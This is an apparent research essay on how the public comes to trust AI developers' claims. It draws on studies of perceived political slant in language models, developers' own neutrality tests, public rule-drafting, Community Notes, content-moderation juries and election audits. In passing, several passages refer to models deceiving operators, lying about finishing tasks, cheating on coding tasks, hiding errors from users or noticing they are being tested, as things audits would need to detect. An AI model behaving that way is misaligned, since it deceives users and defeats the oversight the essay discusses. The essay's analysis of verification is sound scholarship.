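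In January 2025 OpenAI removed from a policy paper the statement that AI models should be politically unbiased by default. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, the company said that it was streamlining the paper and that the Model Spec still stressed objectivity. Critics on the right were then accusing OpenAI of pushing a liberal agenda, and they could easily have read the deletion as an admission of bias.

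Who wrote the rules is partly a question of legitimacy. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, observe that company employees wrote most of the text, that no democratic process produced it, and that no independent body settles disputes over what it means. OpenAI lets anyone on its staff propose changes to its rules, and dozens have contributed. This might reassure readers who worry about carelessness, but it would do little to reassure those who think the whole staff votes the same way.

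### Slant that both parties perceive

Suspicion about the models' answers has some basis. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* summarises a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations comparing answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

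The researchers removed the models' names, so respondents could not simply have been marking down a company they disliked. Democrats agreed, which also makes it hard to dismiss the result as a Republican grievance. However, the study measured how answers looked to Americans, not whether they were accurate. If the evidence on a topic favours one party's position, an accurate answer may look slanted to everybody. A perceived slant also does not show that anyone at the company wanted it, since a model can pick one up from its training text.

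When the researchers added an instruction asking for neutrality, respondents, especially Republicans, perceived significantly less left-leaning bias and were more satisfied with the answers. This is encouraging for developers because such an instruction is easy to add. But a different instruction could presumably push a model towards a party, so OpenAI's pledge about system messages matters more, as does the public's inability to check it.

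In a study published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans what they want from companies that moderate their AI models' output. In both countries, people gave the most support to making answers accurate and safe. They were more cautious about adjusting answers to reduce bias or promote a better society, especially in Germany. A developer can therefore expect broad approval for a rule about accuracy, but it runs into trouble when people disagree about which answer is accurate or suspect that an effort to reduce bias will introduce more bias.

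### What a warning of bias does to a conversation

An experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, shows that this kind of suspicion can make a model less persuasive. In December 2025 and early January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT about one such belief. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

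A random quarter of the participants saw no message before the conversation. Another quarter read a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The last group read the same warning plus some facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and saw a picture of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a picture of him with Trump. The information about Altman was all true, which shows how easily one executive can be made to look like an opponent to either side.

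| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The true loss from the strongest message is probably between 16% and 40%. That message also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general caution that ChatGPT might be wrong made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted mainly to the idea that it was on the other side. A developer may therefore lose little by admitting that its models are imperfect.

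DiGiuseppe and Robison expected that people might stop listening, and so write less or brush the arguments aside. The transcripts show little sign of this. People who had seen the strongest message wrote and argued more than the control group. This looks like motivated reasoning, since they put in extra effort to defend a view they already held. But someone who has just learned that a speaker may be biased also has a legitimate reason to question the speaker more closely. The researchers had in fact given the model an agenda, though not a partisan one, by telling it to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasiveness.

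Among people who saw no message, Republicans were more inclined to think ChatGPT was biased against them, which suggests they already thought so before the experiment. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties. It also did not detectably depend on how partisan people were or how much they trusted AI, but with around 500 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

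This effect may be larger for a developer's assurances than for its model's arguments. A listener can weigh the reasons in an argument about rent control even if she distrusts the speaker, which may be why ChatGPT kept almost three quarters of its persuasive power. But when a developer reports that its model rarely deceived anyone in testing, she has little to go on except the developer's word.

On the other hand, economic policy is a partisan subject, so the political leaning of the training data is much more relevant to it than to how often a model lies about finishing a task. The warnings were also mostly about the model. Only the strongest one mentioned the head of the company, and the five percentage points it added could easily be due to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about distrust of a developer. The closest test of whether suspicion carried over was a question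 about whether people trusted AI chatbots to give reliable information. The strongest message reduced that trust by only 0.10 standard deviations, so political suspicion did spread to reliability in general, but only slightly after one short message.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that must not distort a model's answers. A company can meet part of the requirement by disclosing its system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a model specification can help it win a contract. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal purchasing, then issued instructions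 to agencies. McMullan and Frazier also mention a similar bill in Congress and one that passed the Iowa House.

The case for the order is reasonable. A public agency serves people of both parties, so its answers shouldn't favour either one. The slant study suggests this was a real risk with 2025 models. Companies also had little commercial reason to measure the problem until a large customer asked them to.

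The main objection is that one side of a political dispute is judging who is neutral. Since the order singles out an idea associated with the left, a Democrat may suspect that a model approved under it has been biased to the right. Most Democrats already lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so its approval might make them trust a model less. A company that changes its rules after the order has trouble convincing anyone that it did so on principle, because a company that only wanted the contract would have made the same changes.

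McMullan and Frazier think that the government, as a buyer, has considerable freedom to decline models whose rules it dislikes. It could probably also require companies to publish their rules. But they argue that a law dictating the political content of a model's constitution, or forcing a company to certify its model as "non-biased", would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government could reply that such a document is a set of machine instructions, or a form of advertising, and that courts allow more regulation of both. McMullan and Frazier find this reply more convincing for a rule on how to give legal advice than for one that expresses the company's values.

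If they are right, the government can learn a developer's rules and buy from another developer, but it can't make the developer vouch for its own neutrality.

### The developers' own neutrality tests

Three months after the order, OpenAI published its own measurement of political bias in its models, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A grading model checked the responses for five kinds of fault, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's angry language. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral wording and moderately biased on emotionally charged wording. Its newest models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01%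 of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias.

OpenAI deserves some credit for including provocative questions in its test and reporting that the models did worse on them. But it also chose the topics, wrote the scoring rules and ran the grader. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news analysis, objects that the company never defines bias and mostly measures whether the chatbot acts as if it had opinions or flatters the user's opinions. A model could pass the test while getting political facts wrong in ways that consistently favour one side.

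The 0.01% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased, which is a hundred times the published figure, though it may still be a good result.

Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness in November 2025, after David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims", and that the company pointed out it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. The test gives a model pairs of requests that differ only in political direction, such as essays for and against a policy, and checks whether it answers both with equal care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly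 below models from Google and xAI and above OpenAI's GPT-5.

Anthropic's result is a little more believable because it ranked two rivals above Claude, which a company inventing a flattering score would be unlikely to do. Anthropic also released the test so that others could repeat it. However, a Claude model did the grading, and a reader who thinks Claude is biased has no reason to accept its assessment of itself. Equal treatment is also the wrong standard when the evidence strongly favours one side.

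These tests and the slant study seem to disagree about OpenAI. Ordinary Americans rated its models the most slanted, while its own evaluation found them nearly free of bias. This is partly because OpenAI tested newer models, but the two methods also measure different things. A grader with a list of faults can miss a slant that comes from which facts an answer puts first, and a human judge can mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant. People who already distrust OpenAI would probably find the judgement of thousands of people from both parties harder to dismiss than the company's own evaluation, though nobody seems to have tested this.

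### Letting the public write the rules

If people distrust rules written by a company's employees, the company could ask the public to write them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution. Anthropic then trained a small model on this constitution and compared it with a model trained on one written by its own staff.

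The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, and the model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test while performing about as well at language and mathematics. The two models scored similarly on a measure of political ideology, so public drafting didn't make the model noticeably more neutral between left and right.

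OpenAI has consulted the public but kept more of the decision for itself. In early 2025 it had about 1,000 people review model behaviour and proposed rules. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the participants were not yet representative of wider opinion, although their views led to some changes. Later that year OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers and compared their preferences with the Model Spec. With the October 2026 version, it invited anyone to say where they disagreed. People who respond are likely to be unusually interested in AI, and OpenAI decides which of their objections to accept.

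No published study seems to show that any of this raises trust among people who took no part. Collective Constitutional AI measured the resulting model's behaviour, and OpenAI used its exercises to revise the rules. Taking part might well make someone trust the process more, but an exercise with 1,000 participants includes only about one American adult in 260,000. Everyone else hears about it from the company, which also recruited the participants, decided how to combine their answers and trained the model. Research on lay juries for social media is closer to the question, but those juries decide what a platform should do with content rather than write rules for a model.

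Even a convincing public process for writing the rules would mainly make them more legitimate. A citizen might more readily accept rules that people like her had written, but she would still not know whether the model followed them.

A survey experiment could test whether the effect on outsiders exists. Researchers would show all respondents the same rules but tell each one, at random, that company staff, a government agency or 1,000 randomly chosen citizens had written them. They would then ask separately whether the rules were fair, whether the people who wrote them had a right to set them, and whether the model was likely to obey them. If attributing the rules to citizens improved only the first two answers, a developer would know that public authorship had made its rules more acceptable without making people more confident that its model would obey them.

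## What content moderation shows about accepting a distrusted company's decisions

Social media companies faced a suspicious public years before AI developers did. Their most contested work is content moderation, which means deciding which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. Some users think the platforms let too many falsehoods through and others accuse them of political censorship, so any decision on a divisive post is likely to anger somebody. The companies have tried several ways to persuade people to accept these decisions, and researchers have compared some of them in experiments.

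### From published standards to Community Notes

Facebook published standards for what users could post, and by about 2015 it had thousands of people, many of them contractors, applying those standards. This left the company judging its own decisions. It later brought in outside fact-checking organisations, and if they rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people.

In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested an independent body for appeals, "almost like a supreme court". Price and Price (2023), in *Building Legitimacy in the Absence of the State*, describe how the company held meetings around the world to design it, then appointed members who included a former prime minister and a Nobel laureate. Price and Price see the resulting Oversight Board as an attempt to gain legitimacy without a state to confer it. The Board also took some of the responsibility off Zuckerberg.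 It can overrule the company on individual posts but can only make recommendations on general policy. In its decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it found that Facebook should remove a deepfake the company had left up.

On 7 January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States. It would instead let users add notes to misleading posts, a system it copied from Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Zuckerberg said there had been "too much censorship", a common complaint among Republicans. Meta did not consult its Oversight Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*.

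### Acceptance by people who disagree

The political scientist James Gibson argues that legitimacy matters most when people object to a decision, because it is easy to accept a body's right to decide when you like the outcome. In 2000, for example, the US Supreme Court settled a disputed presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. The losing side complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably fall.

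In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) built this test into a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023. Each participant evaluated 20 imaginary "juries" that decided whether online content was harmfully misleading. The instructions asked participants to suppose that each jury had made a decision they disagreed with, then rate five statements about the jury, such as that it could be trusted and that it should have the authority to decide. The jury's legitimacy score was the average rating on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

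Three experts in the relevant subject, such as health professionals for a medical claim, scored 4.17 when they worked without discussing the content. The table compares the other options with this group. Members of a "qualified" jury had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning.

| Who decides | Points above or below domain experts |
|---|---|
| 30 representative citizens, qualified, with discussion | +0.04 |
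| 30 politically balanced citizens, qualified, with discussion | −0.02 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | −0.04 |
| Three professional journalists | −0.45 |
| Three politically balanced citizens | −0.56 |
| Three representative citizens | −0.73 |
| Three users of the platform | −1.02 |
| A computer algorithm | −1.20 |
| The head of the company | −1.39 |
| A coin flip | −1.39 |

Participants rated the head of the company, with Zuckerberg given as the example, no higher than a coin flip. He presumably knows a lot about misleading posts, so participants must have thought that his interests or his power cancelled out that advantage.

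Juries of ordinary citizens did much better when they were larger, had passed the test and could discuss the case. The effects of these features largely added up, so the best lay juries matched the domain experts. Increasing a jury from three members to 30 raised its score, but going to 3,000 brought no further gain.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the experts, because all their panels had only three members. Letting the experts discuss the content raised their score by 0.16, and a larger panel might have scored higher still. When participants chose between pairs of juries, however, the best lay juries and the best expert panel were about equally popular, each chosen roughly two thirds of the time.

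Republicans and Democrats differed mainly in their opinion of experts. Republicans rated every expert panel lower than Democrats did, and the gap was especially large for fact-checkers. They still preferred experts to a basic lay jury, so it is doubtful that Meta gave its right-leaning users what they wanted when it dropped the fact-checkers. Republicans preferred a lay jury to the best expert panel only when the jury was large, qualified and able to deliberate. Democrats preferred the experts even to such a jury, and independents rated the two almost equally (4.01 for the juries and 3.98 for the experts).

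Republicans did not seem to object to expertise itself. Requiring jurors to pass a knowledge test generally made lay juries more acceptable to them, about as much as it did for Democrats. The exception was politically balanced juries, where the test made no detectable difference to Republicans. Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans distrust experts because of who the experts are, not what they know. In the psychological model of trust, this is a doubt about integrity more than ability.

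These scores can't separate legitimacy from credibility, because the researchers averaged responses to five statements that covered both. Participants also never saw a post or an actual decision. It is easier to accept a jury's decision when you imagine disagreeing about something unspecified than when you watch the jury take down a post you believe is true.

### How much the outcome matters

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier and much smaller experiment that used real posts. The researchers recruited 100 American Facebook users and analysed the answers of the 93 who passed their checks. They chose nine posts involving possible hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, mainly because people in a preliminary survey had disagreed about removing them. Each participant saw four decisions, which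 were randomly assigned to keep or remove the post and randomly attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of Facebook users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

Experts again scored well, with 1.81 points more than the algorithm and 1.68 more than the jury on a legitimacy scale that spans 20 points. Their lead over contractors was smaller and could have been due to chance. But whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, so one step on the five-point agreement scale raised it about as much as replacing the algorithm with experts.

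Some of this comes from the measure itself, since one of its five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision was handled. But Pan and colleagues found consistent results when they analysed the questions separately, so even a company with an excellent process should expect many people to reject it when a decision goes against them. The study had fewer than a hundred participants, too few to show much about differences between the parties.

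When participants compared all four processes, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, well ahead of the experts at 28%. They said it had no beliefs or agenda of its own. Yet only 30% found it the most trustworthy, while 34% found it the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human understanding or performed badly. AI developers rely heavily on models to grade other models, including in their tests of political neutrality. This result suggests that people could think such a grader fair and still not accept its grades.

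Only two of the 25 people who picked experts as most impartial gave independence as a reason. More of them mentioned the experts' training or the fact that several people were deciding. Yet a quarter of the participants worried that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda. Perhaps people notice a conflict of interest but do not think of its absence as an advantage. Pan and colleagues kept the descriptions short, and one participant asked what the experts were experts in. The label "expert panel" may have helped the panel in the same way that "independent experts" does in opinion polls.

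### Reasons and bare verdicts

Social media platforms often label posts as false without explaining why. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested whether an explanation would help. They showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans, balanced between supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. One group saw no fact-checks. For the others, each misleading post carried a flag saying that experts had found it misleading, the same flag attributed to the community of users, or a real note from X explaining what was wrong with it.

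On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for the community flag and 0.63 for the explained note. Since the community flag did slightly worse than the expert one, the note's advantage seems to have come from its explanation and not from ordinary users having written it. The reasons given under Meta's new system therefore probably helped, but replacing professionals with volunteers probably did not.

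The explanation increased trust among both Biden and Trump supporters, but Biden supporters trusted the notes more (0.68 versus 0.58). Among Trump supporters, replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by about four percentage points when the post was neutral or favoured the other side, but by only 2.3 points when it favoured their own side and they had a political motive to resist.

Drolsbach and colleagues did not include an explanation written by experts, which might have done best. They also used only notes that people with different viewpoints had already rated as helpful. A randomly chosen explanation might be much less convincing, and a company's explanation of its own product could be even less so.

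A source's influence also doesn't depend entirely on whether people trust it. The bare expert flag made participants 7.1 percentage points better at recognising misleading posts, and the bare community flag made them 6.0 points better. Drolsbach and colleagues cite surveys showing that 70% of Republicans think fact-checkers are biased, but also research that found fact-checks still have some effect on people who distrust them. Similarly, warnings about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive but didn't eliminate its persuasive power.

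### How Community Notes looks for agreement

On X, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Until early March 2022, when the programme was called Birdwatch, the platform used a majority of ratings to decide which notes the public saw. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents the switch to a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with different points of view find helpful.

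The two methods can give different results. In a simplified, invented example, 90 contributors from one camp and 10 from the other rate two notes. The first note is approved by 81 of the 90 but only one of the 10, and the second by 63 of the 90 and seven of the 10. By majority rule the first note does better, with 82% approval against 70%. The bridging algorithm estimates, roughly, how each note would do with an evenly divided group. The first would get only 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, while the second would get 70%. A large camp therefore can't get a note approved by outnumbering the other side.

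The algorithm infers which camp a contributor belongs to from the notes they have previously rated as helpful, so the division it finds may not be between left and right. In the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, a technical expert gives the example of a country where contributors' ratings depend mainly on what they think of a football star. The algorithm would then look for agreement between his fans and his critics, and a note could pass without agreement across the political divide.

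Contributors take sides. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) analysed almost two million notes on X and found that 71% leaned towards their author's own camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agreement rule is meant to filter these notes, and those that survive seem fairly good. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) mentions a study that found 97% of notes about vaccine misinformation to be accurate. It also reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the system, including some whose own posts have received notes. This is a rare case of corrections that are mostly accurate and that many sceptics accept.

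### Slow or silent on divisive subjects

Because notes require agreement, only about one in ten reaches the public on X, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the share as declining. Some notes appear and then vanish as more ratings come in, especially on high-stakes topics. Many of the rejected notes were presumably bad, but not all of them. The Oversight Board cites a study which found that when someone had proposed an accurate note for a misleading post on X, users never saw the note in 74% of cases.

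Both camps can recognise a cryptocurrency scam, so notes about fraud pass easily, but agreement is harder on politics. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 American elections that had attracted the most votes. They judged 11 accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. One claim that went without a note was that the 2020 election had been stolen.

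Notes that do pass often come too late. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note, and by then most of the people who will ever see the post have usually seen it. In a sample of 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% received a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. Users can also abuse the rule. An influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note about Hurricane Milton. Negative ratings surged within the hour, and the note disappeared.

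Meta's version has the same difficulty. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta replied that its programme was still new and that it labelled twice as many posts a day as the fact-checkers had. Both may be right, since volunteers can write many notes on subjects that professionals would ignore. In the month before the 2026 midterm elections, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes. About a quarter were on American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta used to exempt from fact-checking, but many were opinions or unnecessary context.

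The absence of a note is only weak evidence that a post is true. If half the posts on a subject were false, and 20.5% of the false ones but none of the true ones received notes, a post without a note would still have a 44% chance of being false. At Instagram's rate of 3%, the chance would be 49%, almost the same as the 50% for all posts on the subject.

De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the system is popular partly because it often shows no note. If notes appeared more often on the most divisive subjects, more users would see notes they hated, and trust might fall. This conjecture fits Pan and colleagues' finding that people judge a process largely by whether they agree with the result. Because the system shows a note only when both sides agree, it avoids most of the cases that would test its legitimacy.

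Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies from 2022 to 2025 in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*. They conclude that professional fact-checkers tend to be more trusted but are slower and cover less, while volunteers can handle far more posts but often fail to get their corrections seen. They rate the effect of both on beliefs and behaviour as moderate, and one study that compared the two directly found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation. Strong backfire effects, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, appear to be rare.

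The difference in trust is modest, and the ratings are judgements that three of the researchers reached by reading the studies and discussing each one until they agreed. Thirteen of the 21 studies concerned Birdwatch or Community Notes, so the evidence on professional fact-checkers is thinner. Brandtzaeg and colleagues favour having volunteers find and annotate posts and professionals review the most important ones. The two groups already depend on each other, because professional fact-checks are among the sources that Community Notes cite most.

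Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). These notes still had to pass the agreement rule, so they may be just as accurate as the others. But anyone who trusts the notes because ordinary people write them now has a reason to reconsider.

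### How far the comparison holds

A moderation decision is usually visible. Someone who thinks a label is unfair can read the post, the note and the source it links to, and judge for herself. She can't do this with a claim that a model rarely deceives its operators, because the evidence is inside the company.

This difference weakens the case for copying Community Notes. Crowds of ordinary people can be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers, partly because their members can look things up. If volunteers rated a developer's safety claims without seeing the evidence, agreement across political camps would show only that the claims sounded plausible to everyone. The ratings might make the claims more credible without verifying anything. The volunteers' agreement would mean little unless they had access to the tests and the skill to interpret them, which is an argument for politically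 mixed panels of auditors.

Explanations have a similar weakness. Readers can check the link in a note, but the explanations in a system card rely on evidence that outsiders can't see. If a fuller explanation made people trust the card more, as it did with the notes, their extra trust might have little to do with whether the tests were any good.

Moderation is also partly about values, since deciding whether a post is harmfully misleading means deciding how much harm justifies a label, and expertise doesn't settle that. How often a model lied in 5,000 test conversations is mostly a question of fact once someone has decided what counts as a lie, but that decision involves values too, as does deciding how much risk is acceptable. A lay jury could reasonably decide whether a model that hides a minor error from its user is being deceptive, or whether a certain risk is worth taking. It would be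 much less suited to judging whether the model had noticed it was being tested. Like public drafting of a model's rules, such a jury would make decisions more legitimate but wouldn't verify how the model behaves.

People's existing opinions may affect how they judge alignment claims less than how they judge decisions about posts. Most users know what they think of a post about immigration before they hear the platform's decision, but few have a view on how often a particular model cheats on programming tasks. The choice of auditor might therefore matter more, relative to the verdict, than it did in Pan and colleagues' experiment. But people who fear AI or dislike the company may want the model to fail. Repeating the experiment with audit verdicts in place of posts would show which effect is stronger.

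The line between what users can see and what they can't isn't always sharp. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta over its handling of content connected with Brazil's elections and an Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics complained of suppression. Users could see that the content had gone, but only Meta could see why, so they had to decide whether to believe a company's account of its own software, as they do when a developer says that a model's misbehaviour was an accident. Meta's recent relations with Trump gave his opponents an obvious reason to doubt the explanation, whether or not it was true.

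### Lessons for alignment assurances

Users gave Zuckerberg's decisions no more authority than a coin flip, even on posts they could have read for themselves. This result probably applies at least as strongly to AI. When a developer's chief executive declares a model safe, people outside the company can't check, so accepting the claim takes more trust. The result also agrees with the experiments on AI audits, in which people valued outside assessments above a company's own.

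Martel and colleagues' finding about Republicans and experts should also apply to AI audits, since it concerns the judges rather than what they judge. Where people suspect bias, an auditing body's membership matters as well as its qualifications. A body made up entirely of academics from one city might satisfy most Democrats but few Republicans, however good its work was. But citizens who are acceptable to both parties may not be able to do the technical work, and one or both parties may not accept the specialists who can.

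Community Notes suggests a problem with the obvious solution, a panel that includes people from both sides and publishes only what they agree on. What the panel published would be believable, but it would tend to leave out the findings that divided its members, and a developer could present the omission as a clean result. If the panel also published its disagreements and the reasons for them, readers would at least know that the lack of an agreed finding did not mean approval, though the panel would probably be less popular.

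Finally, Meta's record shows that it matters who can end an outside check. Meta set up its fact-checking partnerships when critics accused it of spreading falsehoods, and dropped them in the United States when political pressure came from the other direction. Its Oversight Board still operates, but largely with what Meta chooses to give it. Meta told the Board it planned to publish data on its notes comparable to X's, including the text and ratings of every note. By November 2026 the public had only a page linking to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. In September the Oversight Board (2026) asked for data on the American programme before any expansion abroad, and said it had not yet received a report it had requested on how Meta would choose countries. By then Meta was preparing tests in 16 Latin American countries.

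This doesn't prove that Meta set up the checks in bad faith, but a company that can end an outside check whenever it becomes inconvenient risks little by accepting one. Sceptics therefore have weaker evidence of an AI developer's good faith when it invites assessors in for a trial period, on terms it can change, than when it has bound itself by a contract or a law it can't cancel alone.

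## Evidence from election audits and vaccine approvals

A county can't skip an election audit that state law requires, and a drug company can't sell a vaccine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it, whereas Meta could drop its American fact-checkers whenever it liked. Election audits and vaccine approvals are technical checks, like tests of whether a model deceives people, and they have to convince citizens who distrust the institution for political reasons. Many Republicans believed Donald Trump's claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election, and before that election many Americans feared that he would rush out a Covid-19 vaccine to win it.

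### What an election audit can establish

After an election, auditors recount some of the ballots and compare the result with the reported one. Justia's *Election Audit Laws* describes two main forms. A traditional audit checks a set share of precincts or voting machines, while a risk-limiting audit checks more ballots when the race is close. Verified Voting (2025), which promotes risk-limiting audits, explains that auditors can stop as soon as they find strong evidence for the reported outcome. If a miscount produced the wrong winner, the audit will very probably lead to a full hand count.

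In one common version, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the reported result is 60% to 40%. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.2, because such a ballot is 1.2 times as likely if the report is right as it would be in a tied race. Each ballot for the loser multiplies the score by 0.8. The auditors stop when the score reaches 10. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. If the reported winner didn't win, the chance that the score reaches 10 is at most one in ten. If the report is right, the auditors need about 120 ballots on average, even in a county with a million voters. For a result of 51% to 49%, the average is more than 11,000.

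Someone reading an AI audit has to guess how often the auditor would pass an unsafe model. In this kind of election audit, the procedure limits the chance of confirming the wrong winner to 10%, provided that the paper ballots are intact and the auditors follow the rules. A reader who accepts those conditions and starts out 60% sure of the winner should be at least 94% sure after the audit confirms the result.

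American vote counts seem to deserve confidence. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compiles audit results in one place for the first time, though it finds that audits vary enormously in how officials conduct and report them. Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group that criticises official assurances about audits, counts 45 states that claim to audit at least some contests.

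### Hearing that an audit took place

In February and March 2023, Jaffe and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans to test how such audits affect voters' confidence. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and some of them were also told how much the audited count differed from the original. The table shows the change in confidence, on the study's scale, compared with people who read nothing about an audit.

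| What people read about the audit | The candidate with the most votes won | The election was accurate and secure | Votes were counted as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| It left the outcome unchanged | +0.005 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| The same, and the count differed by 0.02% | +0.060 | +0.040 | +0.028 |
| The same, and the count differed by 1% | +0.055 | +0.022 | +0.029 |

Only the two larger figures in the first column are statistically significant, and only barely. Merely hearing about an audit had no detectable effect, but the margin of error is about 0.05 either way, so a small effect is possible.

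A 1% discrepancy reassured people as much as one of 0.02%. Most Republicans in the survey thought that elections miscount more than 5% of ballots, so either figure would have been better than they expected. Most people also thought that audits seldom change the winner, so they would learn little from news that an audit had confirmed a result. Similarly, if the public assumes that external audits of AI developers nearly always end well, a developer's announcement that "an external audit found no major problems" may persuade few people unless it includes something they didn't expect.

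Republicans and Democrats largely agreed that audits are good at detecting errors, but they disagreed about how accurate the counts are. Only 13% of Republicans, compared with most Democrats, thought that elections miscount fewer than 1% of ballots. A person can evidently think well of audits in general and still doubt the institution that audits are supposed to validate.

*Public Opinion Quarterly* has accepted a version of the study, which Loffredo lists online as "Trust in the Count". This version is more favourable, concluding that the findings reinforce the expectation that audits increase trust. That conclusion is fair for audits with published details, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much increase in trust when people are told only that an audit took place.

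### Who audits and what they publish

In their conjoint experiment, Jaffe and colleagues asked the same people to compare pairs of counties and say which had the more reliable result. Publishing the audit's results raised a county's perceived reliability more than any other feature, and withholding them from the public lowered it most. Giving the results to the media also helped. People preferred audits of 10% of the ballots to audits of 1%, and they trusted an outside contractor more than election officials. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 discrepancies had no consistent effect, so disclosing a few mistakes is unlikely to reduce confidence much.

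The preference for a larger share of ballots is understandable but partly mistaken. If a race wasn't close, 120 randomly chosen ballots can be strong evidence, but in a county with a million voters that is about one ballot in 8,000, so a rigorous audit can look too small. Verified Voting reports that 61% of voters want risk-limiting audits in their state after learning about them, while 14% don't, so explaining the method probably helps. AI testing may have a similar problem, because 100,000 carelessly chosen situations sound more impressive in a press release than a few hundred well-chosen ones but can reveal less.

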